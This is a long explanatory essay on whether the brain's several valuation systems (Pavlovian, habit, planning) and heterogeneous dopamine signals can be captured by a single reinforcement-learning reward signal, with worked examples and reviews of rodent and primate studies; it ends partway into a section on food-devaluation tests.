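# Multiple valuation systems in the brain, and whether one reward signal can model human value

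## What it would mean for the brain to have one reward signal

A valuation system is a brain process that assigns values to actions or situations by its own method and can influence behaviour. Psychologists and neuroscientists have found evidence for several in humans and other animals, including innate approach and avoidance, habit, and planning. Much of the theory they use comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learners that try to maximise the total of a single number, the reward. Whether one number can adequately represent several systems, and so model what a person values, depends a good deal on what "one reward signal" means.

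Suppose a dieter walks home past a bakery. For a year she has stopped there most evenings for a cinnamon bun, and she now turns towards the counter without thinking. Tonight the smell of hot cheese pastries draws her to a tray by the door. She also plans to lose five kilos by the summer, and when she works out how either purchase would affect that plan, she would rather keep walking. Habit, appetite and planning would each lead her to a different action. She will take only one, and an onlooker who sees which will learn almost nothing about how her brain chose it.

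### Reward and learned value

In everyday speech a reward is a thing, such as a bun, but in reinforcement learning it is a number that the learner receives at a given moment, measuring how good or bad the present event is for that learner. The reward function is the rule that assigns such a number to each event or situation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the environment as returning the reward. That description suits a computer game that keeps score, but an animal's environment provides no score, so something inside the animal has to turn sugar on the tongue into a number. This number is probably best understood as shorthand for the joint effect of many neural signals that register sweetness, pain, warmth and so on.

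A learned value is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. In the philosophy of science paper *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) uses ice cream to illustrate how learned value differs from reward. Ordering ice cream has a high learned value but brings little reward, because the benefit comes later, from eating it. This distinction corresponds loosely to the one philosophers draw between instrumental and intrinsic value.

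Most models also shrink rewards that lie further off. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

V(now) = expected value of [r(now) + γ r(one step later) + γ² r(two steps later) + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away adds 7.29 to the present value. With γ = 0.5 it adds 1.25.

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Under one simple policy, the learner takes the action with the highest learned value nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random, so that it keeps finding out about the alternatives.

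Two agents can share a reward function and still learn different values. Suppose two rats come to the same fork in a maze, with cheese worth 1 at the end of the left arm and nothing at the end of the right. One rat always turns left, while the other turns left half the time. Ignoring delay, the fork is worth 1 to the first rat and 0.5 to the second, although the cheese is worth the same to both. A third rat that has never gone left will value the fork at 0.

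Agents can also differ in how they divide the world into situations. Aronowitz imagines a match of tic-tac-toe in which only one player has played before. Both might get a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The experienced player sorts positions by the board and the running score, while the novice relies on cues such as a slight wince from her opponent. They will attach their learned values to different things and play differently, even though they agree on what counts as winning.

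The dieter's habit and her plan assign different values to walking up to the counter, but both may be estimates of the same future rewards, one made a year ago and the other this evening. The difference in value therefore doesn't show that they serve different goals.

### Learning from errors

The standard account of how an animal could come by its learned values rests on the reward prediction error, the difference between what the learner gets, plus what it now expects, and what it expected before:

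error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) then changes by a fraction of that error:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × error

Here V(now) is the learned value of the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the learned value of the situation it is entering, and r is the reward it receives on the way. The learning rate, α, is a fraction between 0 and 1. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, gives the rule in this form and describes the error as the teaching signal. The rule is convenient because V(next) stands in for all the rewards still to come, so the learner can check its forecast and learn at every step without waiting for them.

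Suppose a tone sounds and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and α = 0.5. The animal starts with no expectations, so V(tone) = 0. The trial ends after the juice, so the value of what comes next is 0. Tones arrive unpredictably and most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting, so we also hold the value of waiting at 0.

| Trial | V(tone) at the start | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice arrives | V(tone) afterwards |
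|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The two errors on each trial add up to 1, and with practice the error shifts from the juice to the tone. If the experimenter withholds the juice on a fourth trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and V(tone) falls to 0.4375. Earlier cues also gain value. If a light reliably comes one step before the tone and γ is 0.9, the tone's value settles at 1 and the light's at 0.9, though juice never directly follows the light.

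*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes an old puzzle about conditioning, called blocking, that the rule explains. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food follows every time, yet the rat's behaviour shows that it has learned nothing about the sound. Under the error rule, this is because the light already fully predicts the food, so the error is zero and the rat has nothing more to learn. If learning simply recorded which things occur together, the rat should learn that the sound predicts food too.

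Schultz and colleagues then proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry this error, and most of the neuroscience of reward has built on that proposal. But the formula takes r as given. It doesn't explain why juice should count for 1, or why it should count for less once the animal has drunk its fill. Schultz and colleagues stress that the reward value of a stimulus varies with the animal's internal state and experience. So even if we showed conclusively that neurons compute the error, we would still have to discover the reward function.

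### Three ways of assigning value

In 2008 Antonio Rangel, Colin Camerer and Read Montague sorted the evidence on choice into three valuation systems. The Pavlovian system assigns value to a small, fixed set of innate responses, such as approaching a cue for food or withdrawing from a cue for harm, though animals can learn new cues for these responses. The habitual system can attach a value to almost any action, and it does so slowly, by trial and error, as in the table above. The goal-directed system works out which outcome an action leads to and how good that outcome is at present. If a rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats its fill, the goal-directed value of pressing drops at once because food is now worth little, while the habitual value stays at the level it reached in training.

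Computer scientists describe the same contrast as one between model-free control, which means choosing by the stored values of actions, and model-based control, which means choosing by working through their consequences. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli explain in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* why stored values become outdated. A value built up from prediction errors sums over past rewards without recording which food the animal received or how hungry it was, so a food's loss of appeal does not by itself change the stored value. Experiments use this limitation to separate habit from planning.

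O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that a brain that can plan also keeps cruder methods because the systems help one another. The older systems may supply groundwork that planning depends on, and planning may in turn speed up the learning of habits. They find this more compelling than the possibility that evolution merely built new circuits on top of old ones, which they think is unlikely because running several controllers uses resources and would need to bring some added benefit. They also see a benefit in having different methods for different situations. Planning is accurate and adaptable but slow and laborious, so it suits a predator stalking its prey much better than it suits prey that must escape quickly.

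The count of three systems is tentative. Rangel, Camerer and Montague noted that the systems probably share components, that each may turn out to be several, and that other researchers had already proposed a fourth, which draws on memories of particular episodes. Two valuations of the same kind can also conflict. Even if the dieter had never seen this bakery before, she might be torn between two goals, enjoying the taste she imagines and losing the weight she plans to lose.

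Researchers have tied these processes to a handful of brain regions that come up again and again.

| Region | What researchers mainly link it to |
|---|---|
| Ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra (midbrain) | Most of the brain's dopamine neurons, with fibres that reach the striatum and the frontal cortex |
| Ventral striatum, including the nucleus accumbens | Learned values of cues, and approach towards them |
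| Dorsomedial striatum (the caudate in primates) | Planning |
| Dorsolateral striatum (the putamen in primates) | Habit |
| Ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex (neighbouring frontal regions) | How much a person or animal prefers an option |
| Amygdala | Pavlovian responses to cues for good and bad events |
| Hippocampus | A map of places and relations that planning can draw on |
| Ventral pallidum (a neighbour of the ventral striatum) | Pleasure in a reward as it arrives |

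The striatum is a deep structure that receives dopamine and helps to select and reinforce actions. *Motivational control of habits*, a preregistered brain-imaging study, follows earlier reviews in placing planning towards the middle of the striatum and habit towards the side. The table simplifies the anatomy. O'Doherty and colleagues list value signals in the amygdala, both frontal regions, the upper and lower striatum, and parietal and premotor cortex. Reward, learned value and prediction error also tend to rise and fall together, so activity that correlates with one may reflect another.

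### Four claims that sound alike

"The brain has one reward signal" can mean at least four things:

- Single teaching signal: one neural signal, the same everywhere, drives all reward learning.
- Single reward function: all valuation systems learn from, or serve, the same rule for what counts as reward.
- Common scale: the brain converts unlike goods into one neural quantity before it compares them. Many authors call this a common currency.
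- As-if reward: some reward function reproduces the agent's behaviour or preferences, whether or not anything in the brain computes it.

People easily move from one of these claims to another, usually from one with good evidence to one with much less. The error formula shows how a brain can have a single reward function without a single teaching signal. If two circuits receive the same reward of 1 for the same drop of juice, but one predicts 0.9 from a tone and the other predicts 0.2 from a dim light, their errors are 0.1 and 0.8. The brain then has two teaching signals but one reward function. Conversely, a brain might broadcast one error to every region that learns, while its innate tendencies to approach and withdraw, which evolved independently of that error, follow a different rule.

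A recording in which two groups of neurons signal different errors about the same event would count against a single teaching signal, if there were also evidence that learning in each target region follows the error that reaches it. The evidence about learning is needed because neurons vary, and variation that doesn't affect what the animal learns would leave the claim largely intact.

A single reward function is harder to test, because an outdated value can look like a disagreement between valuation systems. For example, a rat may keep pressing a lever for a food that has since made it ill, which looks like a habit that values what the rest of the animal rejects. If the pressing fades once the rat has repeatedly pressed the lever and tasted the food, the habit was only out of date, and one reward function explains all of the behavior. A response would count against a single reward function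 if it persisted through any amount of such experience while depriving the animal of the very thing it was working for. A food that becomes less rewarding as hunger fades would not count against it, because a single function can include hunger as an input.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a review of how animals come to pursue good things, argues that Pavlovian and goal-directed behaviour follow distinct learning rules and involve distinct value processes. Distinct learning rules are compatible with a single reward signal, because two systems can learn from the same signal in different ways. Distinct value processes are a more serious challenge, but they would not refute the idea of a single signal unless someone showed that the two processes rank the same outcomes differently in the same animal at the same time, after equal experience.

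A common scale concerns how the brain compares options when choosing. Most theories of choice in the brain assume that an agent works out an expected value for each option and compares the results, though O'Doherty and colleagues point out that some theories do without this step. A shopper who always buys the cheaper item, and considers taste only when prices are equal, never puts price and taste on one scale. She could choose this way even if a single reward function drove all her learning. Conversely, a brain with separate reward rules for thirst and company might convert both into a common quantity when choosing between having a drink and seeing a friend.

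One behavioural test is whether a person's rates of exchange between goods are consistent. If she is indifferent between two apples and one glass of juice, and between one glass of juice and three biscuits, then on a common scale she should also be indifferent between two apples and three biscuits. Persistent inconsistency, beyond what noise and changing appetite would produce, counts against a common scale. Consistent choices, however, do not show that any neural quantity produces them. To show that, researchers need to find neural activity that tracks preference in the same way whatever the goods are, and evidence that the choice depends on this activity.

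*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, an article that applies decision theory to the use of incentives in treatment, notes that the same agent can show different valuations under different experimental conditions because different decision systems drive behaviour at different times. This fits poorly with the idea that one fixed scale underlies everything a person does, but it is compatible with a common scale within deliberate choice, as when a shopper compares two items in front of her.

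The as-if claim is the weakest of the four, and it can be true when all the others are false. For any fixed rule that leads from situations to actions, however many systems produce it, we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent follows the rule and 0 whenever it doesn't. An agent that maximises this reward will behave exactly as the original did. Because such a reward is trivial to construct, a good fit between behaviour and some reward function is poor evidence about mechanism. The fitted reward may even contradict the real one. If the sated rat still presses the lever out of habit, its brain may assign no reward to the food at that moment, but a model fitted to its pressing must assign some.

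Aronowitz distinguishes two ways to interpret models of this sort. A behaviourist uses them to organise and predict what agents do, while a realist takes them to describe representations that the agent uses. The as-if claim requires only the behaviourist interpretation. The claims about a teaching signal and a common scale require the realist one, as does any claim that a single reward function explains how the brain learns.

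The claim of as-if reward has content only after someone has fixed which differences between situations the reward function may respond to. Suppose the dieter, equally hungry each time, takes a bun over a pastry, a pastry over a tart, and a tart over a bun. No set of numbers attached to the three foods will reproduce those choices, because the number for the bun would have to be greater than itself. A defender of the claim can remove the contradiction by attaching the numbers to finer descriptions, such as "a bun when the alternative was a pastry". Three purchases might be enough to refute the claim if the reward function may respond only to what she eats and how hungry she is, but no record of her purchases could refute it if the function may respond to every detail of the shop window.

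## Dopamine recordings: one teaching signal or several

### The case for one signal

The recordings behind the reward prediction error hypothesis came from macaques that received drops of juice. At first, the juice set off a burst of firing in the monkeys' dopamine neurons. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the cue set off the burst instead, and the expected juice no longer changed the firing rate. If the experimenter left out the expected juice, firing dropped below its resting rate. Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out in 1997 that a reward prediction error changes in the same way, as the worked example of the tone and the juice shows.

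According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review, only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired this way. Researchers at the time also had to use the shape of a cell's electrical spikes and its firing rate at rest to infer whether it released dopamine. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, describe how their group later gave dopamine neurons in mice a light-sensitive channel, so that they could identify the cells by their response to a flash of light. In the lateral part of the ventral tegmental area, these cells were very alike. Expecting a reward subtracted from their response to it, and their response curves were scaled copies of one another.

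The anatomy also suggests that dopamine neurons broadcast a single signal. They sit in a few small clusters in the midbrain, but their fibres spread through much of the brain. If the neurons all fire alike, every region they reach receives the same signal.

Recordings show when dopamine neurons fire, but not whether the brain learns from that firing. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this by adding a burst of firing when none would normally occur. Their experiment used blocking, in which an older cue keeps an animal from learning about a new one. Rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that a sound signaled sucrose at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound before the sucrose arrived. When the light later came on alone, these rats spent less time at the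 port than rats for which the second-stage sound had been new.

In the main experiment, every rat went through the blocking procedure. For some rats, a laser made dopamine neurons fire for a second whenever sucrose arrived during the training with sound and light. The laser supplied a positive error where the formula gives 0. On the first test trial, these rats responded to the light more strongly than rats whose neurons the laser could not affect. They also responded more strongly than rats that had received the same pulses between trials, so the timing of the burst mattered. But the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the difference between the groups over all three test trials was only a trend (p = 0.055). No sucrose followed the light during the test, so the rats may have stopped expecting any.

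Steinberg and colleagues also stopped giving sucrose to rats that had learned to expect it, and triggered the neurons when it was due. These rats kept visiting the port more than the comparison groups did, and the difference persisted the next day without the laser. To test whether the laser had made the sucrose itself more valuable, which would have produced a genuine prediction error, the researchers paired the laser with one of two equally liked flavours of sucrose. The rats' preference did not change.

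*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, describes a similar effect in monkeys. A picture followed by juice and stimulation came to evoke a stronger dopamine response than a picture followed by juice alone, and the monkeys learned to choose it within 20 to 25 repetitions.

These experiments are good evidence that a burst of dopamine can drive learning. They are not enough to show that dopamine carries a single teaching signal, because that would also require the same error signal to reach every region that learns about reward.

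### Different errors about the same reward

Dopamine neurons can differ from one another even if they respond to nothing except reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that some of them weight positive errors more heavily than negative ones, while others do the reverse. Suppose a drop of juice is worth either 1 or 9, with equal probability. A circuit that adjusts its prediction equally in both directions settles at the average, 5. If it gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones, its prediction V settles where the upward and downward steps cancel:

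3 × (9 − V) = V − 1

This gives V = 7. Reversing the weights gives V = 3. A drop worth 6 will then produce three different errors.

| Weight on positive errors : weight on negative errors | Settled prediction | Error when the juice is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 3 | +3 |
| 1 : 1 | 5 | +1 |
| 3 : 1 | 7 | −1 |

The differences between the three circuits' predictions carry information about risk that an average would lose. If the juice were always worth 5, all three would settle at 5. In recordings from mice, Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons did differ in the size of reward at which a dip in firing turned into a burst. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to predictions of when a reward will come as well as how large it will be.

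Neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delay. Masset and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found such differences in mice, and a neuron's discount rate in one task was correlated with its rate in another. This variation makes it harder to infer reward functions from conflicts, because two circuits can rank options in opposite ways even when they assign the same value to each reward on arrival. For example, if the options are a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 three steps later, the later reward has a present value of 2.92 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but only 0.5 with γ = 0.5.

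A third proposal, from *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (Lee et al., 2024), is that each dopamine neuron computes its error from only some features of the situation. Suppose juice worth 1 follows a tone and a light, with the tone contributing 0.6 to the prediction and the light 0.3. The full error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In a simple version of the model, one neuron compares half the reward with the tone's contribution, giving an error of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and another compares the other half with the light's, giving 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. These add up to the full error, but a researcher who recorded only the first neuron would conclude that the juice was worse than expected.

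In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), Liebana, Laffere and colleagues trained 40 mice for weeks to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty learned the task. Apart from some trials with a blank screen, every trial had exactly one pattern, so a mouse could do well by using only one side, turning the wheel one way if a pattern appeared there and the other way if it didn't. Some mice did this and became about as accurate as mice that used both sides.

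Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum followed each mouse's strategy. If the mouse relied on patterns on the right, dopamine rose when a pattern appeared on the right but not on the left, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. Water earned after a pattern on the left kept evoking a large dopamine response, even though the mouse was by then earning it reliably. An error computed from everything that predicts the water would have treated the two sides alike. When Liebana and colleagues manipulated dopamine in this region, they changed only the associations the mouse was already using. To reproduce the results, they needed a neural network with several teaching signals, each updating part of the network.

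Evidence from ordinary reward learning alone therefore casts doubt on the idea that every circuit receives the same prediction error. It gives no reason to abandon a single reward function, because a drop of water or juice can have the same value in the calculation in all of these cases.

### Threats and strong stimuli

Responses to unpleasant events are harder to explain with a single prediction error. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, studied the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail. Two of the researchers, Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, later compared the results with their group's recordings from the ventral striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responses grew with the amount of water, and a puff of air, a bitter taste and the omission of an expected reward all reduced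 dopamine activity. In the tail, a puff of air or a loud sound raised dopamine activity, and the amount of water made no difference. The group had earlier seen a response to water in the tail, but it shrank once they masked the noise of the delivery.

The signal in the tail is not simply the reward prediction error with its sign reversed. Neither a bitter taste nor a missing reward excited these fibres, though both are unwelcome. A new cue excited them from its first appearance, before the mouse could have linked it to any outcome.

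The mice's learning showed the same division. Mice normally learn to avoid the side where they get a puff of air, a bitter taste or less water. After Menegas and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, mice no longer learned to avoid the puff but still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller reward. When the researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum while a mouse drank, the mouse later chose that side less often. Stimulating them in the ventral striatum made the mouse choose that side more often.

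This is much stronger evidence against a single teaching signal than variation between neurons is. Two regions receive different errors about the same puff, and interfering with one of those errors changes a particular kind of learning. It is weaker evidence against a single reward function. A puff of air excites dopamine fibres in the tail and suppresses those in the ventral striatum, and both changes favour avoiding it. One function could assign a negative value to the puff and a positive value to the water, with each region learning from one part of the total. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida argue that separate learning systems are useful because each can evolve to suit its own needs. If they are right, something else in the brain has to determine how much danger is worth risking for a given amount of water.

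A puff of air is also a strong physical stimulus, so some of the response to it may have nothing to do with danger. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, tried to separate the two. They taught seven thirsty mice that a tone preceded water, then sometimes withheld the water or delivered a puff of air. Meanwhile they measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. They modelled the response to each outcome as a weighted sum:

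dopamine response = (weight S × sensory intensity) + (weight R × reward prediction error)

The weight on reward prediction error was larger in the striatum than in the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex, while the weight on intensity did not differ significantly between regions. In the striatum, unexpected water raised dopamine more than expected water did, and dopamine fell when expected water did not arrive. In the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, expectation did not significantly change the response to water, and dopamine rose when expected water did not arrive. That rise is hard to attribute to intensity, since missing water has none.

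The puff raised dopamine in every region, including the part of the nucleus accumbens from which Bouchard and colleagues recorded. Dopamine fell below baseline after both a puff and missing water in only 4 of 50 recordings, although it should do so if it simply followed how bad an outcome was. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida's group had found that puffs suppressed dopamine activity in the ventral striatum. One group measured dopamine release and the other measured calcium in dopamine fibres, and they may have sampled different parts of the region.

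One weakness of the model, which Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge, is that stimulus strength and reward prediction error were correlated (−0.62), because the puff was both the strongest stimulus and the worst outcome. When they assumed that a puff carried no reward prediction error, the correlation weakened to −0.30 and the differences between regions hardly changed. A bigger limitation here is that they did not show that any region learns from the sensory part of the signal. The size of the dopamine response did not predict how much the mice licked on later trials. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the sensory part may serve attention, in which case it would not be a second teaching signal.

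### Learning to repeat an action

The tail of the striatum has since yielded a teaching signal that appears to have no place for good or bad outcomes. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a short burst of overlapping tones, and go left or right for water depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. They propose that dopamine in the tail carries an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly the situation predicted that it would do it:

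action error = 1 − predicted strength of the action taken

Suppose a mouse hears high tones and goes left. If the predicted strength of going left is 0.5, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.75. The next time the mouse hears high tones and goes left, the error is 0.25 and the prediction rises to 0.875. The calculation doesn't include whether the mouse gets water, so the numbers would be the same if left were the wrong choice.

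In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded strongly to water and fell when water did not come. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. Outcomes had little effect there, and giving more or less water than expected did not significantly change the response. The response depended on more than movement, since it shrank as the mice learned the task, even after Greenstreet and colleagues accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was also smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and it grew when unfamiliar white noise replaced the usual sound, although the required movement was the same.

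To test whether mice learn from this signal, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail as a mouse left the central port, on trials when the sound favoured the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that side. The stimulation did not bias the choice on the trial when it occurred, so it seems to have acted through learning. Stimulating the tail at the time of the outcome did not produce this bias, and neither did stimulating the ventral striatum during the choice. After a naturally larger dopamine response in the tail, a mouse was also more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path was more similar to the last one.

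The action error reinforces whatever the animal does. In a computer model, a simulated mouse with only this signal chose at random throughout. It learned the task with only the reward prediction error, and learned faster with both signals. At first, the two versions that learned improved at the same rate, because the action error had nothing consistent to reinforce. Once the reward prediction error had made the simulated mouse favour the correct side, the action error strengthened that tendency.

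The mice behaved much as the model suggests. Destroying the tail, or only the dopamine neurons that supply it, slowed learning and lowered the mice's best performance. Briefly silencing the tail's output neurons had no effect early in training, but consistently altered choices once a mouse was right more than about 65 per cent of the time. In the model, the action-based part takes control as the reward-based part's stored actions fade, which would make habits a kind of repetition that does not depend on value.

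Greenstreet and colleagues' findings call for caution. Their statistical model of events in the task explained a median of only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the tail's dopamine signal, against 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum. They also excluded eight mice intended for tail recordings because the dopamine signal in these mice responded to reward. They took this as a sign that the fibres had missed their target, and imaged the brains of six of the mice to check. The exclusion is reasonable if the fibres were misplaced, but excluding mice for reward responses makes it less surprising that the rest showed few.

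The larger problem is that these results conflict with those of Menegas and colleagues. Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum made their mice avoid the side paired with stimulation, whereas Greenstreet and colleagues found no sign of aversion, even with stronger stimulation than they had needed to bias choices. Greenstreet and colleagues did see responses to threats in the same region of the same mice. One possible explanation is that two genetically distinct sets of dopamine neurons reach the tail, one active for threats and the other for movement. The effect of stimulation could then depend on which set it activated more. In both accounts, dopamine in the tail teaches mice something other than how much reward to expect.

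### Errors about neutral cues

Animals also learn how events fit together when no reward is involved, and dopamine may take part in that too. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used a procedure called sensory preconditioning. Rats first experienced two pairs of neutral cues, with A always followed by B and C always followed by D. Later, B came with food and D did not. In the final test, the rats went to the food port more for A than for C, although neither had ever come with food. They must have learned the pairs earlier and used them to infer that A might lead to food.

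In 14 rats, the researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum during the first stage, before any cue had come with food. Each cue initially produced a peak. The peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine marked novelty, but those for B and D shrank faster and further than those for A and C. B and D differed from A and C in being predictable. When the researchers reversed the order in a second group of five rats, so that B came before A, the response to B returned at once. B was already familiar by then, so novelty cannot explain the renewed response.

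Reward prediction error could still explain both the original result and the effect of reversing the order. The rats had already learned to collect pellets from the food port, so any cue in that setting might have carried a faint expectation of food, v. The first cue in a pair would then produce an error of v, and the second an error of v − v = 0, whichever cue came first. This account cannot easily explain the results from a third group of six rats, for which Costa and colleagues swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D should have carried the same faint value, yet dopamine responded again to the unexpected partner. The swap is the most informative part of the study, but it and the reversal had the smallest samples.

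These recordings alone cannot show that the rats used the signal to learn. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) addressed this by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats learned relations between events, with and without reward. In all three experiments, the cue before the stimulation did not acquire value of its own. Instead, the rats linked it to whatever came next, whether food or another neutral cue.

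This makes the blocking result harder to interpret. Steinberg and colleagues' rats may have gone to the port because the light had gained value, or because it now led them to expect sucrose in particular. Both would produce the same behavior until the value of the sucrose changed. A dopamine burst can therefore restore blocked learning even if it isn't the model-free error in the formula.

Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue just after a reward, reversing the usual order. Rats trained this way associate the cue both with that particular reward and with its absence. Silencing dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area at the switch from reward to cue abolished both associations. Control tests showed that the cue had not become unpleasant or lost its salience. Seitz and colleagues,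 like Costa and colleagues, conclude that dopamine errors act as a general teaching signal.

If they are right, one kind of signal could still serve most learning, but it would respond to more than reward. That would support the claim that there is a single teaching signal but weaken the case for calling it a reward signal. The tail of the striatum would still be hard to fit into this account. Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant dopamine response there to sounds alone, and the error they propose concerns the animal's actions, regardless of what events follow.

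### Looking backwards from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, interpret the classic findings differently. To compute a reward prediction error, the animal must predict from the tone how much juice will follow. On their account, the animal instead looks back from the juice and compares how often the tone came before it with how often the tone occurs overall.

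Suppose we divide a session into short periods. The tone occurs in 10 per cent of them and juice in 5 per cent, and the tone precedes 90 per cent of the juice deliveries. The backward contingency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which makes the tone a likely cause. The animal can still recover the forward prediction by Bayes' rule:

chance of juice after the tone = 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.45

On this view, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues' model also reproduces the main results that researchers had taken as evidence for prediction errors, including the effects of reward size and probability, blocking and unblocking. Both theories therefore explain the monkey recordings and the laser experiment in rats, so these results can't settle which theory is right.

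The timing of rewards gives better grounds for choosing between models. In the usual error model, each pairing of cue and reward produces another step of learning, so more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a 2026 study of mice, found that the rate of learning per reward was proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes learns ten times as much from each reward as one rewarded every minute, so six rewards in an hour teach it as much as sixty. The researchers explain this with a backward-looking dopamine model. One could patch the error formula by making the learning rate α grow with the interval, but the formula itself doesn't imply that it should.

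Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come, and they report that the dopamine response to cues reflects this. They too reject the idea that learning builds up from pairings of cue and reward.

Defenders of prediction errors have replied with their own experiment. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a 2026 paper from the opposing side, describes and disputes it. Qian and colleagues weakened a cue's link with reward by adding rewards that the cue did not precede. In one condition the added rewards came without warning, and in another a different cue announced them. Suppose a tone preceded all of 10 rewards, and the experimenter then adds 10 more without the tone. The tone now precedes half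 of the rewards in both conditions, so a simple backward calculation implies that its link should weaken equally. A forward-looking animal compares the chance of reward when the tone sounds with the chance when there is no cue. Unannounced rewards raise the chance of reward without a cue, while announced rewards mostly don't change it. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the link more, as the forward account implies.

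*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may come to treat two cues as alike if both precede the same reward. Every cued reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original link. This could be true, but it adds an assumption to the simple backward calculation. One test would be to have the two cues precede different rewards, which should make mice less likely to treat them as alike. If the original link were still protected, the reply would be much less convincing.

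The dispute bears more on what the teaching signals carry than on how many there are. Jeong and colleagues' theory is compatible with a single dopamine signal that reaches many regions. Like the error formula, it doesn't explain the reward function, because it has to assume that juice is an event whose causes an animal should learn.

### How much of the single teaching signal survives

Dopamine very probably carries more than one teaching signal. The clearest evidence comes from the tail of the striatum, because researchers have both recorded a different signal there and changed what mice learn by stimulating it or destroying its source. They disagree about whether the signal concerns threats, actions or both, but under every leading interpretation it differs from the ordinary reward prediction error.

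At least in much of the ventral striatum, dopamine seems to rise and fall roughly as a reward prediction error would, and dopamine bursts from the ventral tegmental area seem able to cause learning. Researchers have not settled whether the forward prediction error correctly describes that signal or is only a good approximation of something more general.

Reward also keeps a special role even if Greenstreet and colleagues are right about the action error, because in their model the action error can only strengthen a preference that the reward prediction error has already begun to form. The preference can then outlast the reward that produced it. The researchers note that in the part of the primate brain that corresponds to the tail of the striatum, associations between cues and actions can persist for more than 100 days without reinforcement. A reward function fitted to such behaviour could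 therefore be months out of date.

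## Devalued food and the two-step task: habits and plans

Stored values become outdated, so psychologists can separate habit from planning by making an outcome less desirable after training (devaluation) and checking whether behaviour changes at once.

### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test in the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the procedure:

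1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter spoils the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by using lithium chloride to make it feel sick after eating some.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

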